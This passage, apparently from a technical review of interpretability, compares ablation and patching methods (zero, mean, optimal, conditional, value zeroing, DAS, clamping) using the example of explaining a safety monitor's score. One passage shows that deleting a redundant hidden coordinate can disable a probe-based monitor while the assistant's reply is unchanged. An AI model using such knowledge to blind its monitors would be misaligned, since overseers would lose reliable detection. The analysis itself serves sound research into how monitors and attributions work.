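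The 2 reflects the readout's complete reliance on $h_1$. The 0.1, as with the copied feature earlier, reflects only how much $h_1$ exceeds the value predicted from the kept unit. The marginal answer's weakness is that it relies on the state $(0, 2)$, in which $h_1$ is about six standard deviations from the value predicted from $h_2$. A linear readout treats this state like any other, but the later layers of a transformer may not.

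### How much the choice changes the results

Li and Janson measured the effect of each ablation on GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. They removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and recorded how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, averaged over the prompts.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this effect (median component) |
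|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation. The highest-ranked components also differed between the two methods, whose results had a correlation of 0.590.

Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over optimal ablation to spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does. This follows from their definitions. The small effect of optimal ablation is not evidence for the method, since they trained the constant to make that effect small. They acknowledge that a trained constant may bring into use mechanisms the model didn't previously rely on for the task, so the result is safest treated as a lower bound on a component's importance.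 The correlation with counterfactual ablation is better evidence because they didn't train the constant to produce it, but only if counterfactual ablation is the right standard.

Part of the difference between mean and resample ablation comes from the order of averaging. Prediction difference averages the outputs over the replacements and then takes one difference. Li and Janson measure the damage from each replacement and then average the damage, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. In the two-unit layer, with squared error averaged over natural states, the damage from ablating $h_1$ is 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation, although both give an attribution of 2 at the state $(2, 2)$. The medians for GPT-2 small are roughly consistent with this factor of two.

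The choice of removal method can also affect where a function appears to be located. Li and Janson removed the subject from factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 XL, then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. The best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability when they removed the subject with Gaussian noise, and 42.6% when they used an optimal constant. They had trained the constant to reduce the loss that remained after restoration, which favours a high peak. This objective doesn't explain why the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less with the constant, averaging 1.7% compared with 7.0% with noise.

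A broad claim about a model's components can hold under different replacement values even if the scores of individual components change. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components that matter for six tasks in five language models, most with two to four billion parameters. They zeroed the components they found for one task and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. With one of their two selection methods, zeroing a task's own components reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing those of other tasks. Their conclusions, including that these components are not specific to a task, held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

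In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) varies how much of the hidden state he replaces. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and built simpler versions of it by reducing a hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. To test whether a simpler version computes the same way, he swapped some units' values for those from another image, made the matching swap in the original network and checked whether the two predicted the same digit. One simplified network agreed with the original in 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee concludes that fidelity is defined only relative to a stated distribution of interventions and recommends reporting it for several distributions. Attributions also depend on the intervention, so they should be reported with the replacement used and the set of prompts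 it came from.

### Why conditional sampling is difficult here

A hidden state has thousands of units, and each of them is likely to be predictable from the rest. Li and Janson assert that one can recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, though they don't measure this. For a linear readout $w \cdot h$, the conditional and marginal attributions of unit $i$ are

$$w_i\,\big(h_i - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid h_{\setminus i}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_i\,\big(h_i - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\big)$$

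If Li and Janson are right, the first bracket is close to zero for every unit, however large its weight. With a perfect sampler, every unit would then appear unimportant. They infer that it makes little sense to require natural states when editing internal components. The narrower conclusion that a single unit is too small a part to remove conditionally seems better supported.

Estimating the distribution also requires a lot of data. A normal model of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. With fewer sampled states than units, a linear regression that predicts one unit from the others can fit the sample perfectly and still predict badly on a new state.

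The scores also depend on the choice of axes. We can rewrite the two-unit state in terms of the scaled sum $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the scaled difference $d = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This rotation doesn't change the computation, and the readout becomes $(u + d)/\sqrt{2}$. On the current prompt, $u$ is 2.83 and $d$ is 0. Their variances are 1.95 and 0.05, and their correlation is zero, so they are independent and conditional sampling is the same as marginal sampling. Removing $u$ has an effect of 2 and removing $d$ has no effect, whereas conditional removal of the original units one at a time gives a total effect of only 0.1.

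Rotating a hidden state until its coordinates are uncorrelated makes them independent if the states are normally distributed, but otherwise they can still be dependent. Requiring uncorrelated coordinates also doesn't single out one set of axes, because if the analyst rescales the coordinates to have equal variance, any further rotation leaves them uncorrelated. Finally, an uncorrelated direction may not correspond to anything the model uses as a unit, a problem that also affects attempts to erase a concept by removing a whole subspace.

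Normalisation makes the coordinates even more dependent on one another. In most current language models, each block first normalises the hidden state it reads. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the units and divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, the normalised units sum to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others. Conditionally removing one unit from this normalised state therefore gives an attribution of exactly zero in every network.

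Removing a unit before normalisation avoids that result but can rescale the other units, because many models divide the state by its root mean square. For example, the state $(6, 1, 1, 1)$ has a root mean square of 3.12, so the next block receives each small unit as 0.32. If an analyst sets the large unit to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and the block receives each small unit as 1.15. The attribution of the large unit then includes the effect of making the others 3.6 times larger.

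Other token positions carry information about the removed part. By layer 10, attention has carried information from "surgery" to the tokens after it. If the analyst replaces the state at "surgery" after that layer, the states at "on", "Friday" and the question mark can still indicate that the user is having an operation. A sampler that takes these positions into account will tend to restore the information about the surgery. If it ignores them, the new state may contradict them. If the analyst also keeps the states from the layer below, nothing is left to sample, because those states determine the removed one exactly. The term "conditional" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies which positions and layers are kept.

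Finally, every mean and probability depends on the set of prompts. Suppose $h_1$ averages 0 over all conversations but 1.6 over those about medicine. Mean ablation on the current prompt gives 2 with the first set and 0.4 with the second. Li and Janson average over prompts from the task they study, which preserves what those prompts have in common. This suits a study of how the model distinguishes between those prompts. For the reviewer, an average over medical messages could hide the information that makes a message medical, which the monitor may be reacting to.

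### Learned samplers of hidden states

Generative models are the most flexible conditional samplers for photographs and text, and researchers have started to train them on hidden states. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion hidden states from a middle layer of Llama, Meta's family of language models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles its training data, here a vector of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers.

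Luo and colleagues compared the generated states with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the means and covariances of two samples differ. They also tested a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

| Language model | Two samples of real states | Best diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
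| Llama with 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The autoencoder had an easier task because it reconstructed real states, whereas the diffusion model started from noise. Luo and colleagues also mixed real states half and half with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into the larger Llama. This raised Llama's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

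They describe the generated states as almost indistinguishable from real ones, but the distances are more than twice the lower limit set by sampling error. A plot of the two directions with the most variance supports their description, but the accuracy of a conditional sample depends mainly on directions with little variance. If a sampler for the two-unit layer has learned a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the Fréchet distance between the two distributions is only about 0.009, yet the conditional attribution of $h_1$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A small overall distance is therefore weak evidence that the attributions will be accurate.

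The model also cannot yet serve as a sampler for the hidden-unit formula, because it generates whole states and has no input for the units an analyst wants to keep. Its clean-up procedure adds noise to every unit and may change all of them, including the kept ones. An analyst could try a technique from image inpainting that resets the kept values at every generation step, or train a new model to fill in random gaps, as Frye and colleagues did for tabular data. Either version would need its own tests.

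A learned sampler would also have to cover more than one position, since Luo and colleagues model each token's state separately. They trained their model on web text, which differs from the text a chat monitor processes. When they applied the model trained on the base version of Llama to the instruction-tuned version, the rise in loss after the clean-up grew from 0.05 to 0.09. Even without these problems, a good sampler would give single units scores near zero if the rest of the state predicts them. Learned samplers look more promising for larger parts, such as the whole state at one position.

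### Removing what one position passes to another

Zeroing the whole state at one position is a poor way to measure how much the state at another position depends on it, because zeroing also redirects attention. In an attention head, each token has a key and a value, which holds the information the token passes on. The head compares each key with the query of the token gathering the information, which helps determine how much attention each token receives.

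Suppose that in some head, the last token of the flagged message gives 60% of its attention to "surgery" and 40% to the other tokens. The head computes these percentages by dividing positive weights, here 6 and 4, by their total. If the reviewer zeroes the state at "surgery", its key also becomes zero (ignoring bias terms), and its weight falls to $e^0 = 1$. The percentages become 20% and 80%, so the head still attends to the zeroed position, and the contribution of every other token doubles.

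*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes value zeroing to avoid this. With $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ and $v_j$ for the value, a head gives token $i$ the sum

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Value zeroing sets $v_j$ to zero in every head of one layer and leaves the keys and queries unchanged, so the attention weights stay at 60% and 40%. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's original output at position $i$ and its output with $v_j$ zeroed. It therefore includes the effects of the feed-forward block and normalisation, which attention weights leave out.

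The paper tests value zeroing on sentences in which a single cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" makes the answer "do" rather than "does". BERT was correct 96% of the time. Value zeroing gave the cue more weight in every layer than the other methods of measuring context mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The test is stronger than a comparison with human judgement, because BERT could hardly do so well without using the cue. It is less clear that the cue should score highly in every layer, because the information can also reach the masked position through a third token that received it from the cue in an earlier layer.

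Value zeroing is still zero ablation, so it has the same problem of choosing a replacement. The head's output also shrinks, because the 60% of attention on "surgery" now contributes nothing. A large cosine distance may reflect changes in directions that the rest of the network ignores. For the flagged message, the reviewer should record the change in the monitor's score rather than the cosine distance.

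### Direct and total effects

Suppose the reviewer zeroes the output of an attention head in layer 15, five layers before the monitor reads the state. Holding the outputs of the layers in between at their original values gives the direct effect, and recomputing them gives the total effect.

If the monitor is a linear probe on the hidden state, the direct effect can be computed without rerunning the model. The state is a sum of everything written to it, so a head that wrote the vector $o$ at the last token contributed exactly $w \cdot o$ to the log odds, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. Suppose this contribution is 1.2, and a feed-forward block in layer 18 responds to the head's output by writing a vector that lowers the log odds by 0.5. The direct effect is then 1.2 and the total effect is 0.7. Both are correct, but only the total effect predicts how much the score changes when the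 head is deleted.

Researchers can also calculate a direct effect from a model's weights. Gould, Ong and colleagues did this in *Successor Heads* (2023) to find attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They took each token's representation after the first feed-forward block, applied the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converted the result directly into scores for the next token. They counted a head as a successor head if the correct successor outscored the other tokens in its sequence in more than half of the cases. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the calculation assumes that the head attends only to the token in question and that no later layer intervenes, it shows what a head can contribute but doesn't establish what it did on a particular prompt.

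### Estimating many removals from one gradient

Measuring total effects takes a lot of compute because each removal needs its own run. In activation patching, also called counterfactual ablation, an analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted version, then copies one component's value from the corrupted run into the clean one. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or up to 350,208 components when counting individual neurons instead.

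Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a component has the value $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, then

$$f(a) - f(a') \approx (a - a') \cdot \nabla_a f(a)$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of ablating every component. The same formula can estimate zero or mean ablation, with $a'$ set to zero or the mean. But it can't distinguish mean ablation from the average of many resample ablations, because it is linear in $a'$.

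The estimate relies on gradients, so it can be inaccurate when the score does not change linearly. The monitor's score of 0.93 corresponds to log odds of 2.59. If patching one component lowers the log odds by 4, the score falls to 0.20, a drop of 0.73. The slope of the score at 0.93 is $0.93 \times 0.07 = 0.065$, so the gradient estimate is a drop of only $4 \times 0.065 = 0.26$. The reviewer can avoid this error by measuring log odds instead of the score, but the layers between the component and the monitor are also nonlinear, so the estimate can still be wrong.

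Li and Subramani use two refinements. One uses integrated gradients along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Because the whole input changes along that path, not just one component, the result only approximates patching, however many points are used. The other replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same examples had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components they selected for a given task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Agreement this weak between the methods means that at least one of them doesn't accurately rank components by the effect of patching them. The reviewer can use either method to shortlist components, but would still need to patch each one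 individually.

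## When edited hidden states leave the range the model normally produces

An edited hidden state can make a nonlinear unit in a later layer respond in a way it almost never does on natural inputs. Take the two activations from the earlier example, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes

$$r = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - 1)$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On the current prompt the state is $(2, 2)$, the input to ReLU is −1 and the unit is silent. If an analyst sets $h_2$ to 0, the input becomes 1 and the unit fires at 1. The occlusion score of $h_2$ is therefore −1, which suggests that $h_2$ was holding the unit down.

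This correctly describes the function, but, as in the earlier example, $h_2 = 0$ is about six standard deviations from normal when $h_1 = 2$. On natural states the unit fires about once in 1,300 cases, and its output reaches 1 less than once in a billion. Drawing $h_2$ from random prompts gives an average output of 1.08, nearly the same as setting it to zero. Drawing it from its distribution given $h_1 = 2$ gives an average of about 0.0002.

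The unit can also distort a monitor's score. Suppose each increase of 1 in $r$ lowers the monitor's log odds by 3, and $h_2$ affects the monitor in no other way. Zeroing $h_2$ would then activate the unit and lower the score from 0.93 to 0.40. The reviewer would attribute 0.53 of the score to $h_2$, although the unit was inactive when the monitor produced the original score.

### Exchanging values between natural states

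Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs produce. They prove that exchanging single coordinates between natural states will create divergent ones for most shapes of that set. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One state lies at $c + (r, 0)$ and another at $c + (0, r)$. An analyst who combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gets $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

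$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is 41% further out than any natural state. In general, exchanges are safe only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

The theorem shows that some exchanges leave the set, but not how many. If the states fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random exchanges do. The theorem also doesn't cover mean ablation, which never takes a state out of this disc because it moves the state towards the centre. Mean ablation can still produce very unusual states when units are strongly correlated. The natural states of the correlated pair form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, and mean-ablating the second unit moves $(2, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$. Measured in standard deviations along the axes of that ellipse, this increases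 the distance from the centre from 2.0 to 6.4.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in Llama models for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two classes.
- Reconstruction replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions along which exchanging values between two prompts changes the answer as intended. They tested a variant called Boundless DAS.

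They used the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one set must travel to match another set. For all three methods, the edited states were further from natural states than a second natural sample was. They note that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some divergence has no effect on the computation.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from the range the model normally produces is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. If a layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and an edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. An edit can also be harmless if it changes the size of a quantity but not its sign, and later layers use only the sign.

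Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim the analyst wants to make. The main case is a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an edit. In their example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network chooses class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of natural state. The analyst adds the mean difference between the classes to the class-B states, hoping to turn them into class A.

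| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the predicted class. For the first kind of class-B state, the change comes entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. For the second kind, it comes through unit 1, which is also active in some natural class-A states. An analyst who checks only the predicted class cannot distinguish the two cases.

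As a check, they project the edited states onto the line segment between the two class-A states. Both land on its midpoint, where all three units are inactive, and the class no longer changes. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the network doesn't classify the midpoint as A, even though it is the average of two class-A states. The projection therefore also cancels the change that went through unit 1. Mean ablation can have the same problem, because an average of natural states may not be a state the network treats normally.

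A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a context value $v_4$ pushes the network towards a third class, C. The first edited state is still classified as A when $v_4$ is below 0.75, but as C above that. By the same arithmetic, no natural state is classified as C until $v_4$ exceeds 1.25. An analyst who tested only contexts with low values of $v_4$ would think the edit had worked as intended.

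Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to control the output may not care that unit 3 caused the change, but it matters for a faithful attribution.

### A direction that borrows an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already found a way for an edit to produce the right answer through the wrong route. They begin with a network that turns one number $x$ into three hidden units and reads them out again:

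$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with $x$, but the output ignores it, so it is causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Now take the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, and patch it with its value from another input $x'$. The hidden state becomes

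$$\left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right)$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The network behaves as if the direction carried the input, although the third unit hasn't changed. The first unit supplies the variation and the second turns it into an effect.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John prompts. With DAS, they searched for a single direction that controls which of the two name positions the model favours. They searched once inside a feed-forward block that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patch worked as intended and the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

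| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its remainder without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire state | −8% | 123.6% |

The block has 3,072 units, but at least 2,304 dimensions of that space have no effect on its output. The direction found in the block lost most of its effect when its component in those dimensions was removed, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. When the block's weights were replaced with random matrices, a search still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than the original one. A random block can't have learned anything about names, which is good evidence that a search can succeed without locating something the block does.

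Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural variation in a hidden state generally includes directions that have no effect on later layers, so a faithful direction can include a part with no effect too. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

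The 20% figure depends on keeping the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define subspace patching with a vector of length one, which gives an output of 5 and keeps the patch's full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in the toy network it removes the loss. The toy network still can't show whether the test distinguishes faithful directions from illusory ones, because the illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and 40% without it. The output depends on only one direction, so any full patch of that direction replaces the whole output.

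Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the preference for a name can shrink by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues address this in their paper, noting that several components often share a task, so three components with such an effect could change the answer together. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact. This objection applies less to the experiment on names because it tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

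Wu and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated the experiment on names: patching the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and patching the block changed 4%. Both sides therefore agree that this block contributes little information about the position of the names. They disagree about whether a direction that still changes answers when patched should count as a discovery about latent structure. That question matters less for attribution, where a score of 46.7% would correctly measure the patch's effect but poorly explain how GPT-2 chose the name.

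### Planting pathways in language models

In most real models nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this measurable by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. A planted unit reads a direction $u$ in the normalised input $\tilde{x}$ of a later feed-forward block and computes

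$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is silent on all these prompts, so the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes the state past the threshold activates it.

Each modified model had 24 such units. One task was to choose "are" or "is" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". An edit succeeded if it made the model give the answer to a paired prompt. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, using full patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS. They repeated each edit with the planted pathways switched off. If the decision flipped, the edit had originally succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

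They then asked which measures could identify these cases without access to the switch. The table shows each measure's AUROC on the pronoun task, which is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Chance is 0.5, and each range covers the four models.

| Where the planted signal goes | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
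|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| One existing unit | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| 64 existing units | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| 128 existing units, each kept within its natural range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Distance from natural states did worse than chance in every row. A second measure, the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states, gave almost identical results, and neither exceeded 0.62 on the verb task. Successes that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. This is partly a result of the design, because they made the pathways strong. Passing the threshold by one natural standard deviation typically moved the logit difference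 by about 3. Naturally occurring pathways might need larger edits.

When failed edits were included, distance was better at identifying edits in which the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers usually draw conclusions from successful edits, and for those a short distance doesn't indicate that the edit used the right mechanism. Grant and colleagues found a more favourable result in a small synthetic network, where the earth mover's distance explained 73% of the variation in how well 30 trained alignments transferred to new classes. That analysis compares whole training runs, so it doesn't show that distance can identify individual edits that used the wrong mechanism.

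One proposed algorithm isolates the unnatural part of an edit, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. In Liu and Chen's tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 depending on the model, task and pathway. The algorithm may miss a vector that is harmless on most states but activates a pathway on the one being edited.

### Clamping the units downstream

The method that Liu and Chen propose looks at what the edit does to later layers. They first record the range of each downstream feed-forward unit over natural prompts with the same answer as the edited run, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values. They then repeat the edit and force every unit to stay within its range, layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values. If $D$ is the logit difference after the edit and $D_c$ is the difference with the units clamped, the score is

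$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_c)\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ over natural prompts}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much of the decision as a typical natural prompt has in total. Harmless divergence scores 0 if later units don't respond to it.

In the opening example, the unit $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - 1)$ fires on fewer than 0.1% of natural states, so the upper limit of its range is 0. When an analyst zeroes $h_2$, clamping sets the unit back to 0, and the apparent effect on the monitor disappears.

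Clamping worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks. The new units are a weak test, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because the natural range of these units is zero and clamping switches them off just as the experimenters do. The pathways through existing units are a more informative test, but they still produce the kind of activity that clamping is designed to detect.

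The hardest test was the pathway spread over 128 units. Each unit stayed within its own range, but the combination was unnatural, like $(2, 0)$ in the correlated pair, where each coordinate is common on its own. On the three larger models, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Projecting the activity onto nearby natural states before clamping raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. But on the pronoun task it scored only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, so no method was reliable for this kind of pathway.

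### Searches that find the wrong mechanism

Optimised edits are especially at risk because the search rewards any direction that gives the right answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2 but 47–76% for Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to the task's strong natural signal.

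They also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions with the most natural variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the signal, the restricted search should fail. On the pronoun task, the restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with the first three kinds of pathway, mostly by using those pathways. A high success rate for an optimised direction therefore does not by itself show that the model normally uses that direction.

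In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of unrestricted DAS successes that relied on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5% on the pronoun task. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the restricted search also succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

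### What happens in unmodified models

To find out how often the failures seen with planted pathways occur in unmodified models, Liu and Chen applied clamping to them and counted the successful edits with an HPC score above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted DAS, the average share of such edits was at most 0.8% for any model and task. Restricted DAS, which excluded one main direction and the previously found DAS direction, succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these edits scored above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal extended beyond the excluded directions.

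Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 restricted successes exceeded 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from edits at the final token after layer 20, which pushed units that are active on natural prompts outside their usual range. Full patches at the same place produced no such cases, and unrestricted DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

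Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they have no switch to confirm the mechanism. Later layers may also compensate for clamping in ways that make the edit look more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The edited states were 2.5 to 7 times further from the natural surface than fully patched ones. But a full patch inserts a real state from another prompt, so almost any artificial edit would look distant by comparison.

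The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only for pathways that the method can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations of normal values. The method also covers only feed-forward units at the final position, so it could miss an effect that travels through attention or another token. In the two largest models, it checked only every second layer.

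### Zero and mean ablation

These experiments concern patching, reconstruction and optimised directions. They don't measure how often zeroing a unit, or replacing it with its mean, activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The 81% to 100% shares for DAS are weak evidence about ablation's error rate, because an ordinary ablation doesn't search for a successful direction. The risk for ablation can still be inferred, because nonlinear units respond to an edited state in the same way whatever procedure produced it.

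In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, zeroing the state along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is the same as patching in the value for $x' = 0$. The output falls from $x$ to 0, so the direction gets full credit for a signal that the third unit carries. Zeroing the three units separately gives the right result, since only the third changes the output. Ablating a direction that mixes units can therefore assign credit wrongly even without patching.

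Their experiments on facts come closest to this in a real model. They approximate an edit to the weights of GPT-2 XL by replacing a state $x$ with

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

When the vector $v$ has length one, this is zero ablation of a direction. They measured success as the increase in the probability of the new, false fact, divided by the largest possible increase. After they removed the part of $v$ that later weights ignore, every score was below 0.001. However, they fitted $v$ to reproduce the weight edit and did not restrict its length, so the result doesn't show what happens when an analyst zeroes a direction chosen in advance.

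Single units can mislead too. Grant and colleagues describe a layer with the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel. At $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1. Zeroing $h_1$ lowers it to 0, and zeroing $h_2$ raises it to 2, so the two units receive attributions of 1 and −1. Both describe the effect of an impossible state, since the pair contributes nothing in normal operation. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could occur if a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

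The reviewer could adapt the clamping test to an ablation. After zeroing part of the state at "surgery", the reviewer would clamp the units between that edit and the monitor to the ranges they have in similar conversations, and record how much of the drop in the monitor's score remains. The clamped units would have to include those at "surgery" and the positions after it, because an unnatural response can begin there and reach the last token through attention. Liu and Chen have not tested this use.

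## Why removing one unit or direction can miss information the model uses

Ablating one unit or direction can mislead even when the hidden state stays close to normal, because the state may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with the state $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. A probe that reads only the first coordinate stops working, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second without error. The effect on the model's output depends on which coordinates the later layers use.

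| What the later layers compute | Output after the deletion | Attribution of the first coordinate when $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | 0 | 1 |
| The average of the two | $y/2$ | 1/2 |
| The second coordinate | $y$ | 0 |
| 1 if either coordinate is 1 | $y$ | 0 |

Each attribution correctly describes the first coordinate, but none measures how much the model depends on $y$, because $y$ is still available in every row. If the monitor reads the first coordinate and the assistant reads the second, deleting the first disables the monitor and leaves the assistant's reply unchanged.

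The example works only if the probe ignores one of the copies. An ordinary regularised probe would weight them equally, and deleting its direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, would remove both. In a trained network, a probe's direction rarely matches the difference between the two classes' average states this well, because the fitting also accounts for noise that the units share. If the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and that difference is 0.6, deleting the direction leaves 80% of the distance between the averages, which a new probe can use.

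### Refitting the probe

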